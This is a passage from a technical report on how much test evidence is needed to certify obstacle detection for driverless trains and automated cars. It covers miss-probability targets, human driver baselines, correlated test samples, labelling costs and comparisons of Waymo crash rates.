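Counting encounters with obstacles instead of hours saves effort only if the developers stage the encounters. In normal service, all the trains in the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied would together take about nine months to meet 299 obstacles, and nearly 800 years to run for 300 million hours. A test team that stages ten encounters a day would finish 299 in a month.

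A safety target that limits misses must also limit false alarms, since a detector that always reports an obstacle never misses one. Tagiew proposes plotting the distance at which a system detects a given share of obstacles against its false alarms per hour. Because the track is almost always empty, false alarms have to be much rarer than misses, and testers can measure them only by running the system for many hours. If the operator accepts one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 hours, the system must run for 30,000 hours without one to pass the test.

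The 1 per cent can also be an average over very different situations. If the assessor wants it shown separately for adults, children, cars and fallen trees, by day and by night, the test needs about 300 encounters for each of eight groups, or about 2,400 in total.

### What train drivers achieve

Railways record collisions but rarely near misses, so nobody knows directly how many collisions drivers prevent. Lahneche and colleagues estimate the number by comparing good and poor visibility. They assume that obstacles are equally frequent in all conditions, and that a driver can never stop in time at night or in a curve. Every obstacle in poor visibility then leads to a recorded collision, which reveals how frequent obstacles are. In the region, 41.55 per cent of train running took place by day on straight track, but only 33.72 per cent of the accidents happened there. The share of collisions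 that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 28.4 per cent,

with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15.7 to 39.8 per cent. Over all conditions, drivers avoid only 11.8 per cent.

This interval covers the sampling error in the 611 usable records, but the assumptions could move the result in either direction. If people and animals are on the track more often at night, drivers account for less of the difference between the daytime and night rates. On the other hand, Lahneche and colleagues count track as curved if its radius is 10 kilometres or less. At a radius of 10 kilometres, the straight line to a point 650 metres ahead is never more than about 5 metres from the track, so a driver can often see that far. If drivers avoid some collisions in curves, the true share is higher than 28 per cent.

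Field experiments collected by Tagiew help explain why the share is so low. In daylight, drivers noticed a person at a median distance of 240 metres and a car at 300 metres. At night, they noticed both at less than 60 metres. A train travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs 652 metres to stop. If the driver brakes for a person 240 metres away, the train reaches that person at about 103 km/h.

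A target for an automatic system must therefore include a detection distance. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes trials in a shunting yard in which a system based mainly on stereo cameras detected people at about 50 to 70 metres in good daylight. With the same braking, a train travelling at 36 km/h can stop within 50 metres. On a regional line, a system with that range could report every person on the track and still prevent few collisions.

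Tagiew and Balaji published a dataset of 711 driver reactions to make the human reference more precise. In two simulators, 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw an orange or brown cube on or beside the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres wide and appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track. The researchers varied the speed (40, 100 or 160 km/h), the colour contrast and the train protection system. For each reaction, they recorded the time since the cube appeared, the distance to it and the time left before the train would reach it.

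The dataset describes how quickly drivers react, but it does not yet provide a target for misses, because neither the cleaned data nor the project report gives the number of cubes that drivers failed to notice. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving this number from the raw data or from new experiments. They also found that the logarithms of the reaction times may not follow a normal distribution, so they recommend statistical tests that don't assume one.

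The measurements cover 35 combinations of conditions, with 15 to 25 reactions for each. Even if drivers had missed no cubes in a combination with 25 reactions, the upper limit on their miss probability there would be about 11 per cent. That is too imprecise to show whether drivers meet a 1 per cent target in any one combination.

The drivers also met a cube every few minutes, whereas a driver in service may go hundreds of hours without an obstacle. They knew what to look for and did not have to decide whether it was dangerous. They probably performed better in the simulator than they would on a real line, so a target based on their results would be stricter than one based on drivers in service.

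### Whether matching a driver is enough

Even when the human driver is the agreed reference, the number of tests required depends on which aspect of driving the applicant compares. Thomas and Conrad report that simple approaches assume a human error probability of 10⁻³ per hour, which they consider a comparatively demanding target for a perception system. An hourly failure rate of 10⁻³ would be 100 times too high even for SIL 1, so the target is demanding only if it means one error in 1,000 tasks. In that case, testers need 3,000 encounters without a miss.

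Comparing the share of collisions that a system and human drivers avoid takes far fewer encounters. If the system actually avoids 40 per cent of collisions in good visibility, a test with about 100 encounters has an 80 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that the system beats the drivers' 28.4 per cent. This calculation treats the human figure as exact, although its confidence interval reaches almost 40 per cent.

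The 1 per cent target limits the share of obstacles a system misses, which is different from limiting collisions, because a train can still hit an obstacle that the system has detected. A miss adds a collision only if timely detection would have prevented it. In the accident data, the three most frequent types of incident, which include a person on the track, each occur once in roughly 2,700 to 5,500 train-hours. Suppose a train meets a person once in 4,000 hours, the system misses 1 per cent of these people, and timely detection would prevent 12 per cent of the collisions. The misses then cause about 3 × 10⁻⁷ additional collisions per hour, three times the European design target for an accident with one death. The two approaches are therefore closer than they look from their units, at least for a system that sees no farther than a driver. A system with a longer range could prevent more collisions,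 so each miss would do more harm.

Lahneche and colleagues argue that nobody should expect an autonomous train to avoid every collision when human drivers cannot. They call for obstacle detection at least as good as a driver's, with a longer range to reduce the speed at impact. The regulation supports this comparison because it allows an applicant to match an accepted reference system.

For road traffic, the ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister took a stricter position in 2017. It held that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition it called a positive balance of risks.

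Proving an improvement can take much more evidence than ruling out a deterioration, as Kalra and Paddock found for driverless cars. Human train drivers prevent so few collisions that an automated system could improve on them by a large margin, which a small test can detect. But a system that beats drivers on average could still be worse than them at detecting some people, such as children. In Russian field experiments listed by Tagiew and Balaji, the average detection distance was 323 metres for an adult-sized target and 186 metres for a child-sized one.

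Another objection is that obstacle detection replaces only part of what a driver does. Tagiew and Balaji accept this and propose to compare each function separately. Tagiew lists other tasks of the driver, including hearing and feeling a collision and noticing rails buckled by heat, damaged overhead lines and loads slipping on passing trains. Müller and Schmidt (2024) assume in *Beyond object identification* that drivers also interpret what they see and anticipate what might happen next. For example, a driver may sound the horn for children playing beside the line before any of them steps onto the track. A test that counts only objects on the track does not measure this ability.

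Passing 299 encounters would therefore show that the system detects obstacles well enough, but not that the whole train is as safe as one with a driver. The applicant has to assign the driver's remaining tasks to other equipment or staff, or show that dropping them adds no unacceptable risk. Some of these tasks may need stricter targets than obstacle detection. Lahneche and colleagues want high integrity for the equipment that detects a collision, because a train may continue at full speed and derail if a collision goes undetected.

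## When test results say something about operation

A test of 299 encounters without a miss supports a miss probability of at most 1 per cent only if the encounters are a random sample of those the train will meet in service and the results are independent of one another. The testers must also know the right answer in every case. Conditions in service must stay as they were during the test, and the developers must not have used the test cases to build or tune the component. Each of these requirements is hard to meet for learned components.

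### Matching the operational profile

Bertolino and Strigini (1998) write in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that a failure rate from testing is only as trustworthy as the match between test inputs and operational inputs, which is difficult to judge. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that in a domain as complex as road traffic, nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

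A calculation shows how much a mismatch matters. Suppose that 20 per cent of the obstacles on a line appear on rainy nights, and that a detector passes 300 independent encounters without a miss. The table gives the highest overall miss probability a detector could have on this line and still have a 5 per cent chance of passing.

| Rainy-night encounters among the 300 | Upper limit on misses on this line, 95% |
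|---|---|
| 150 | 1.6% |
| 60 | 1% |
| 30 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 0 | 21% |

If 60 of the test encounters are on rainy nights, the test has the same mix of conditions as the line, and the limit is the usual 1 per cent. With fewer, a detector can be poor on rainy nights and still pass, so the limit is higher. With 150, the limit is also higher, because the test has too few encounters in other conditions.

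Testers can correct for a mismatch in this way only if they know the profile. They know it poorly for obstacles on railway tracks, because railways rarely record near misses.

Running many tests does not make up for testing the wrong inputs. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had a good record on Ariane 4, but Bertolino and Strigini point out that a single realistic test could have exposed the defect.

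### Thirty frames per second

A camera that takes 30 images per second records 300 frames of a person who is in view for ten seconds. These frames amount to little more than one test, because the clothing, background and light hardly change in that time, and a detector that recognises the person in one frame will probably do so in the others. Even if the detector reports the person in every frame, the rule of three does not support a miss probability of at most 1 per cent, because the rule assumes 300 independent tests.

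Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of frames and m is the number of frames per obstacle. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors in two frames of the same obstacle are unrelated, and 1 if the detector gets an obstacle's frames either all right or all wrong.

| Correlation ρ | Independent tests that 300 frames of one obstacle are worth | Obstacles needed to equal 299 independent tests |
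|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 270 |
| 1 | 1 | 299 |

A faster camera does not help much. One obstacle is never worth more than 1/ρ tests, however many frames show it.

The formula describes the uncertainty of an estimated failure rate, so it is only a rough guide for a failure-free test. Such a test also has no errors from which to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count obstacles instead of frames. Bertolino and Strigini recommend the same for software in general. They define one demand on an emergency shutdown system as the whole sequence of plant states that should trigger it, and one demand on aircraft software as a whole mission. Failures often depend on each other over short periods, but whole missions are usually independent.

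Separate encounters can depend on each other too. Suppose a test team stages ten encounters a day for 30 days, using the same dummy and the same stretch of track throughout each day. If errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 encounters provide about as much evidence as 107 independent ones, which supports a limit of 2.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The team would need 84 days to support the 1 per cent limit, unless it lowers the correlation by varying the dummy, the place and the time of day.

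### Missed stop signs, wrong labels and inputs outside the scope

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how imperfect test conditions reduce the number of errors allowed in a test. Its example is a component that looks for stop signs in images from a car. The component fails dangerously if it reports with certainty that there is no stop sign when there is one. The probability of this must be at most 0.002, with a confidence level of 0.9999.

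The test uses 100,000 images of stop signs on public streets in Germany. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 of them on average, and this number typically varies by about 14 in either direction. A component passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs, because one exactly at the limit has only about one chance in 10,000 of doing so. The test needs no images without stop signs, because only missed signs count as dangerous.

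This threshold assumes that the car always stays within the intended scope, which here means public streets in Germany. If a share s of the inputs in operation lies outside the scope, and the test supports a failure probability of at most q within it, the overall failure probability p satisfies

p ≤ q(1 − s) + s.

The last term treats every input from outside the scope as a failure. Kläs and colleagues choose this worst case because there are infinitely many such inputs and nobody can test a representative sample of them. An input can fall outside the scope because a driver crosses into France or the authorities introduce a new sign. New buildings and new types of vehicle also change the scenes, so s grows with the time since the test. With s = 0.0005, q may be at most 0.0015, and the number of misses allowed in the test falls from 148 to about 106.

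The developers can recover part of this by checking the car's position. If half of the out-of-scope inputs come from trips abroad and the check recognises 99 per cent of these, the test may contain about 127 misses. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but doubt that a safety case can put a number on their benefit. Nobody has a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs on which to measure such a detector.

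Wrong labels require a similar deduction. If both the person who labels an image and the network overlook a sign, the test records a correct answer. Images that are hard for people are often hard for the network too, so Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure. If 0.1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the test must show fewer than 64 misses. With both deductions, the limit for the test falls to 0.0005, which allows about 25 misses in 100,000 images.

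Developers can estimate the share of wrong labels by having several people label the same images and comparing the results. This can underestimate the share, because two people who both overlook a dark object will agree on the wrong label.

Adding test images does not reduce the deduction for wrong labels or the deduction for inputs outside the scope. If these two shares together exceed the target, no test can support the target on these assumptions, however large the test is. For example, if a detector may miss only one obstacle in 100,000, fewer than one label in 100,000 can be wrong. Well before the two shares reach the target, improving the labels and the scope helps more than adding images.

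### Tuning against the same test set

Suppose developers test 20 versions of a network on the same 299 encounters, and every version has a true miss probability of exactly 1 per cent. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The developers could then present a version that passed, even though none of the 20 is better than the limit.

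The correction is cheap if the developers fix all k versions before the test. The number of encounters becomes

n ≈ ln(k/α) / p,

which is about 600 for 20 versions and 990 for 1,000.

In practice, developers look at the images that a version missed, add similar images to the training data and test again. If a version misses three of the 299 encounters and they correct only those three, the next version may pass without a miss while its miss probability in service hardly changes. Adjusting the confidence level cannot correct for this, because the encounters have become training data.

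An independent assessor can prevent this by keeping the encounters secret and reporting only whether each version passed. As long as every result is "fail", the developers learn nothing they could use to fit the next version to particular test cases, so the correction for fixed versions still applies. A test that allows ten attempts needs about 530 encounters instead of 299, and the assessor has to plan for all ten from the start.

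Reusable-holdout methods, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists proposed in 2015, give developers more detailed feedback. A program compares a version's error rate on the training data with its error rate on a hidden test set. If the two are close, the program returns only the training error rate, so the developers learn almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they differ, it returns the hidden-set error rate with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once the developers reach the limit, they need a new hidden set.

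These methods suit development better than certification. At best, their general guarantees limit the error of an answer to roughly 1/√n, where n is the size of the hidden set. For 100,000 images this is about 0.003, which is more than the stop-sign target of 0.002. The final claim therefore needs cases that nobody has used for tuning. If the component fails and the assessor shows the developers which cases it missed, the next certification test needs new cases.

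### The Bremen test for neural networks

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) at the University of Bremen propose a test that uses a network's internals to check whether the test images cover its behaviour. They developed it for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. They allow a single network to miss 4 per cent of obstacle images because their design combines several networks and conventional image processors.

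They begin with an ordinary black-box test. To estimate an error probability of 0.04 to within 0.001 at 99.9 per cent confidence, they need

n ≈ 3.09² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.001²,

or about 370,000 images. They call the independence of these images the "crucial problem". A cow and a car are different cases to a person, but a network may process them in much the same way, so a varied set of obstacles may leave parts of the network untested.

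This objection is about coverage more than independence. If the images are a random sample from operation, the formula holds whatever happens inside the network. But the objection is serious for developers who assemble images from a list of obstacle types, because they do not have such a sample.

Peleska and colleagues therefore divide all possible images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can gradually turn the first into the second without changing the network's result along the way. Labelled training and validation images show which classes contain obstacles that the network misses. The estimated probability of a dangerous error is then

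P(miss) ≈ sum of P(class) over all known classes of missed obstacles + P(unseen classes).

The second term again assumes the worst, namely that the network misses an obstacle in every image from an unseen class.

The required number of images follows from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get every kind of coupon at least once. In the worked example, ten types of obstacle appear alone or in pairs, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, so there are 330 error classes, each with a probability of about 0.00012. On average, it takes 52,617 images for every class to occur at least once. In simulations, a batch of 90,000 was always enough.

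Five such batches contain 450,000 images. They support the claim, at 99.9 per cent confidence, that the network misses an obstacle in at most about 2.1 per cent of all images. Only half of the images in the example show an obstacle, so the network may miss up to about 4.2 per cent of those, slightly more than the 4 per cent it is allowed.

To set an upper limit on the probability of an unseen class, Peleska and colleagues add an imaginary class to the simulation. With a probability of 10⁻⁴, it would have appeared in every batch. At 10⁻⁵, one of the five batches missed it, so they take 10⁻⁵ as the limit. The rule of three gives a similar limit more directly. If none of the 450,000 images falls into an unknown class, the total probability of all unknown classes is at most 7 × 10⁻⁶ at 95 per cent confidence.

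The number of classes in this example is invented, because no public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks existed at the time. A real network could have far more. With ten times as many error classes, each a tenth as likely, seeing every class at least once would take about 716,000 images on average, nearly 14 times as many as before.

The classes also contribute less to the error estimate than the formula suggests. The testers actually calculate the estimate by dividing the number of missed obstacles by the number of images, as in a black-box test. The classes do provide evidence that the test has covered every known way the network goes wrong.

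The most questionable assumption concerns the source of the images. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, which describes an earlier version of the method, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) assume that testers can draw independent images of obstacles from a large database. Random draws reflect the database, which may differ from what trains encounter on the line. If the database has no image of a person lying between the rails in a dark coat, a million draws will not show how the network reacts to such a person.

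Peleska and colleagues expect that developers will have to produce many of the images by altering existing ones. If developers make 90 variants of each of 5,000 photographs, the 450,000 images count, in the worst case, as only 5,000 independent tests. The limit on unseen classes then rises from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴.

Repeated tuning can also bias this test. In Gleirscher and colleagues' method, if too many images fit no known class, the developers retrain the network with more samples, determine its classes again and repeat the runs. These runs need fresh images, or the developers will be testing the network on images they already used to improve it.

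### Rare conditions and coverage of the ODD

Developers find and correct frequent errors, but errors that need an unusual combination of conditions survive development. If 1 per cent of obstacles appear on rainy nights, a detector that misses one in ten of those and one in 1,000 of the rest makes half of its misses on rainy nights. A random sample of 300 encounters contains about three on rainy nights, and the detector has a 73 per cent chance of getting all three right. Random sampling would take about 30,000 encounters to collect 300 on rainy nights, but a test team can stage those 300 directly.

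Burton asks for test inputs that represent operation and can also reveal failures, for example by covering every class of input and the extreme cases. Doing both with one set of tests is hard, because a set with many difficult cases produces more failures than normal service would. Testers must weight the results by the operational profile to estimate the failure rate in service.

Suppose engineers divide an ODD into four types of obstacle, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and three distances, which gives 144 combinations. The table compares two ways to allocate 1,440 encounters, assuming the detector misses nothing.

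| | Random sample from operation | Ten encounters in each combination |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the average miss probability in operation, 95% | 0.2% | 26%, for any mix of conditions |
| Upper limit within each combination, 95% | None for a combination that does not occur in the sample | 26% |
| Chance of overlooking a detector that always fails in a combination with a share of 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 0% |

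The random sample gives a much better limit on the average. The systematic test detects a complete failure in any combination, such as a detector that never recognises children at night in snow, and its limit does not depend on the operational profile. To show a miss probability of at most 1 per cent in every combination, testers need 299 encounters in each, or about 43,000 in total. This takes 144 times the effort of the basic test, but the result holds on every line within the ODD, however often each combination occurs there.

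The systematic test covers only the differences that somebody thought to list. For example, an obstacle as dark as the ballast can be missing from all 144 combinations. Records from operation give an idea of how much the list leaves out. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, the share of future cases that will be of a new kind roughly equals the share of recorded cases whose kind occurred only once. If 15 of 1,000 recorded obstacles were the only ones of their kind, about 1.5 per cent of future obstacles will be of a kind not in the records.

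If the applicant has to count all of these as misses, as Kläs and colleagues do with inputs from outside the scope, the applicant cannot meet a target of 1 per cent, even with a detector that never misses a known kind of obstacle. The applicant then needs longer records, or evidence that the detector also recognises objects unlike any in its training data.

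## What the test data costs and who pays for it

Showing a miss probability of at most 1 per cent takes 299 encounters with obstacles, or about 43,000 if the claim has to hold separately in each of 144 combinations of conditions. The cost of such a test campaign is

C = E + H × (v + s + d) + N × (l + r).

E is the price of the sensors and other equipment. H is the number of hours driven, and each hour costs v for the vehicle or train, s for safety staff, and d for transferring and storing the data. N is the number of images or encounters for which somebody must establish the right answer, and each costs l for labelling and r for review.

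In a campaign with staged encounters, most of the money goes on driving, because the team places the obstacles and already knows the right answers. Suppose a train, a closed stretch of track and a crew cost €10,000 a day, and the team stages ten encounters a day. Then 299 encounters cost about €300,000, while 43,000 cost €43 million and take one team almost twelve years of daily testing.

Labelling recordings from ordinary traffic can cost far more than the driving itself. A car that travels at 100 km/h and keeps one image every 10 metres collects 10,000 images an hour. If a person needs five minutes to label each image, labelling one hour of driving takes 833 hours.

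### An estimate for road perception

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates the cost of proving from labelled images alone that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. The estimate starts from German traffic in 2019, which had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. The average driver probably causes a death less often than that, so the paper's upper value is ten times this distance, or 2.5 billion kilometres. Each later step in the estimate multiplies or divides the number of images.

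| Step | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | 10 | Statistics, upper value assumed |
| Distance between labelled images | 10 m | 1 m | 10 | Assumption |
| Factor for confidence | 2.99 (95%) | 9.21 (99.99%) | 3 | Calculation |
| Safety compared with human drivers | 10 times better | 100 times better | 10 | Assumption |
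| Share of the permitted risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | 5 | Assumption |
| **Images to label** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** | **15,000** | |
| Labelling time per image | 5 minutes | 90 minutes | 18 | Literature and assumption |
| Hourly wage | €9.19 | €15 | 1.6 | Minimum wage, upper value assumed |
| **Total cost** | **€1.16 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** | **450,000** | |

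The lower total is about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. For the upper total, Gottschalk and colleagues give 5.18 × 10¹⁷ euros in their table but only 51,800 trillion in their text. Multiplying 23,000 trillion images by €22.50 gives about €518,000 trillion, so the table is right and the figure in the text is too low by a factor of ten. The lower total also contains a small error: five minutes at €9.19 an hour cost €0.766, not the stated €0.775, which changes the total by about 1 per cent.

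The range is wide mostly because of the assumptions. Labelling time has the largest effect, followed by the distance per death, the spacing of the images and the extra safety required of the machine, each of which contributes a factor of ten. The statistics contribute only a factor of three.

Even the lower total depends on assumptions that an assessor might not make. If perception only has to match human drivers and is allotted the whole permitted risk, the number of images falls to 75 billion and the cost to about €57 billion. Because injuries are roughly 127 times as frequent as deaths in the German data, a test that counts injuries would cost about €450 million, which a large car manufacturer could pay.

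The estimate also combines two kinds of test. The distance it uses comes from the frequency of fatal accidents, which testers can notice without labelled images. Testers need labels when the component only processes recordings and they have to find its mistakes. But most mistakes in single images harm nobody, so even a fully labelled recording would not give a death rate without a model of which mistakes cause accidents.

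### Fewer labels, or cheaper ones

Developers could save most of the work by labelling only the relevant events, but Gottschalk and colleagues do not assume this saving because nobody has shown how to separate the dangerous images from the rest. Some fatal accidents with driver assistance systems began in situations that people would have considered harmless.

Their objection is weaker for a claim about misses on demand, because the relevant event is then an obstacle on the track. If one appears every 1,000 hours, testers can avoid nearly all the labelling by skipping the empty track. They still need a way to find the obstacles without relying on the component, such as a laser scanner, driver reports or collision records, and they will not count any obstacle that is missing from all of these sources.

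Another reply is that a program can do the labelling. It can spend more time on each image than a component on a moving train can, and it can use images from later in the recording. Once it has recognised a person at 50 metres, it can trace that person back to the images taken at 300 metres. People then check only a sample of obstacles. They can't simply check random images, because most show empty track. To show that the program overlooks at most one obstacle in 1,000, they must check 3,000 obstacles without finding an error. At Gottschalk's prices, with one image per obstacle, this costs between €2,300 and €67,500. Showing that it overlooks at most one in 100,000 costs between €230,000 and €6.75 million.

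Automatic labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a large language model to classify about 2,650 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, and compared the results with data fields that the model had not been given. The model was right about airbags in 95 per cent of the cases that could be scored, and about the type of crash in 74 per cent. It identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The operators had written the reports, and the model's labels tended to follow their description of events. Image labels have different errors, but a labelling program trained on similar images to the component may miss the same obstacles.

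Developers can also run the component in the background, on live images, while a person drives. The railway already pays for the train and the driver, so v and s add almost nothing to the campaign's cost, and a miss by the component harms nobody. Storage becomes the limit, because a camera taking 20 one-megabyte images a second produces 72 gigabytes an hour. A fleet that needs 300,000 hours to meet 300 obstacles would record about 22 petabytes per camera position.

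Developers can avoid this by saving only the moments when the component and the driver disagree, but then they lose the cases that both missed. Running the component in the background also cannot show what happens when it is in control. This matters more for a car than for an obstacle detector on a train, because the car's driving changes what other road users do.

### A taxi service as a test campaign

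Passengers of a driverless taxi service help to pay for the miles that provide the evidence. The service needs no safety driver on board, and nobody has to label images to detect crashes. It can therefore afford distances that a fleet used only for testing could hardly reach. According to the RAND report, 100 test cars would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The US company Waymo reported in 2026 that its taxis were driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate at which they would cover the same distance in 16 months.

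Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated data page, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its benchmark is the police-reported crash rate of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The crash numbers in the table are calculated from the published reductions. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

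| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The benchmark for "any reported injury" includes crashes that people do not report to the police, estimated at 32 per cent of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The other two benchmarks have no such correction.

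The reduction depends on the type of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed the first 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of their eleven crash types showed a significant increase. By June 2026, Waymo counted 15 such intersection crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169.

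The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report even light contact, while human drivers report only some of their crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or company name. They counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that met this test.

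The crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. For crashes with cyclists the ratio was 1.19, based on three crashes, and the interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is too wide to show an effect in either direction. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark.

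The two comparisons agree on the overall reduction in injury crashes, although their benchmarks differ greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues expect 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it corrects for unreported crashes and reflects the busier streets its taxis use, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo estimates a 90 per cent reduction in the city, and Teoh and colleagues estimate 76 per cent. The choice of benchmark therefore changes the estimate more than chance does, but Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either one.

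### Objections to the comparison

Driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang measured the effect across all driverless operators, using only crashes severe enough for a fair comparison. Somebody was injured in 28 per cent of these crashes, 44 per cent of those with an occupied driverless car, and 66 per cent of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars thus account for about 42 per cent of the difference in severity between driverless and human drivers' crashes.

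If Waymo's injury crashes increased in the same proportion, from 28 to 44, its advantage would shrink from 82 to about 72 per cent. This adjustment is rough because Jang's sample differs from Waymo's. Waymo points out that its count includes people outside the taxi and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is also 82 per cent, so empty cars cannot explain most of the result.

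*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also objects that regulators collect crash reports for monitoring, and that using them to compare risks requires assumptions about how much and where each fleet drives. Companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator. The evidence for Waymo is therefore of little use for judging its competitors.

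Reviewing the reports also takes more work as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and settle disagreements among three readers, a procedure they call unsustainable. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

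Some critics accept the comparison with human drivers but find the standard too low. Streetsblog (2026), a transport policy news site, calls it a "way too low" bar. Teoh and colleagues also write that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a system "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

Insurance data offer a partly stricter test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than recent cars with modern assistance systems, and 92 per cent fewer than all cars. Drivers of newer cars can also be impaired, however, so this does not answer the objection about impaired drivers.

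### What the mileage says about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million Waymo miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have had 1.1 on average over that distance. It would also have had a 33 per cent chance of having none, so the clean record is weak evidence that Waymo's fleet has a lower rate than human drivers.

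At this human rate, a fleet must drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. It needs 215 million miles if it has one fatal crash and 285 million if it has two. The crash-free distance is about half RAND's 275 million failure-free miles because the human rate used here counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets, which happen about twice as often per mile as deaths do nationwide.

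Waymo has passed the first two distances, but it does not report fatal crashes separately. About three crashes in its data caused a serious or fatal injury. On this calculation, the mileage would be just enough only if at most one of them was fatal, so one misclassified crash could change the result. Waymo also leaves the severity of a crash open when it cannot obtain the police report. The company itself considers its mileage too low to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

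Waymo's fleet would need to drive about 1.36 billion miles without a fatal crash to show a fatal crash rate ten times lower than that of human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, that would take six and a half years. Waymo's totals combine miles from many software releases, so they reflect its service over several years better than the current version.

Waymo lacks this evidence at first in a new city. It reported significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and by June 2026 the expected number had risen to 1.9. Waymo had no serious crashes and lists a reduction of 100 per cent, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of the same record.

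### Large fleets and small series

A small series of trains collects hours far more slowly than a taxi fleet. The table assumes that the taxis average 25 miles per hour, which gives 160,000 hours a week, and that a series has 50 regional trains, each running 15 hours a day. The required hours are for the highest failure rate that each safety integrity level permits.

| Level | Failure-free hours, 95% | Taxi fleet with 4 million miles a week | 50 regional trains |
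|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 2 weeks | 1.1 years |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 19 weeks | 11 years |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3.6 years | 110 years |

The price per vehicle differs in the same way. A campaign that costs €10 million adds €1,000 to each of 10,000 cars and €200,000 to each of 50 trains. A regional train costs millions of euros, so its buyer may accept the extra €200,000 once, but is less likely to accept it again for every new software version.

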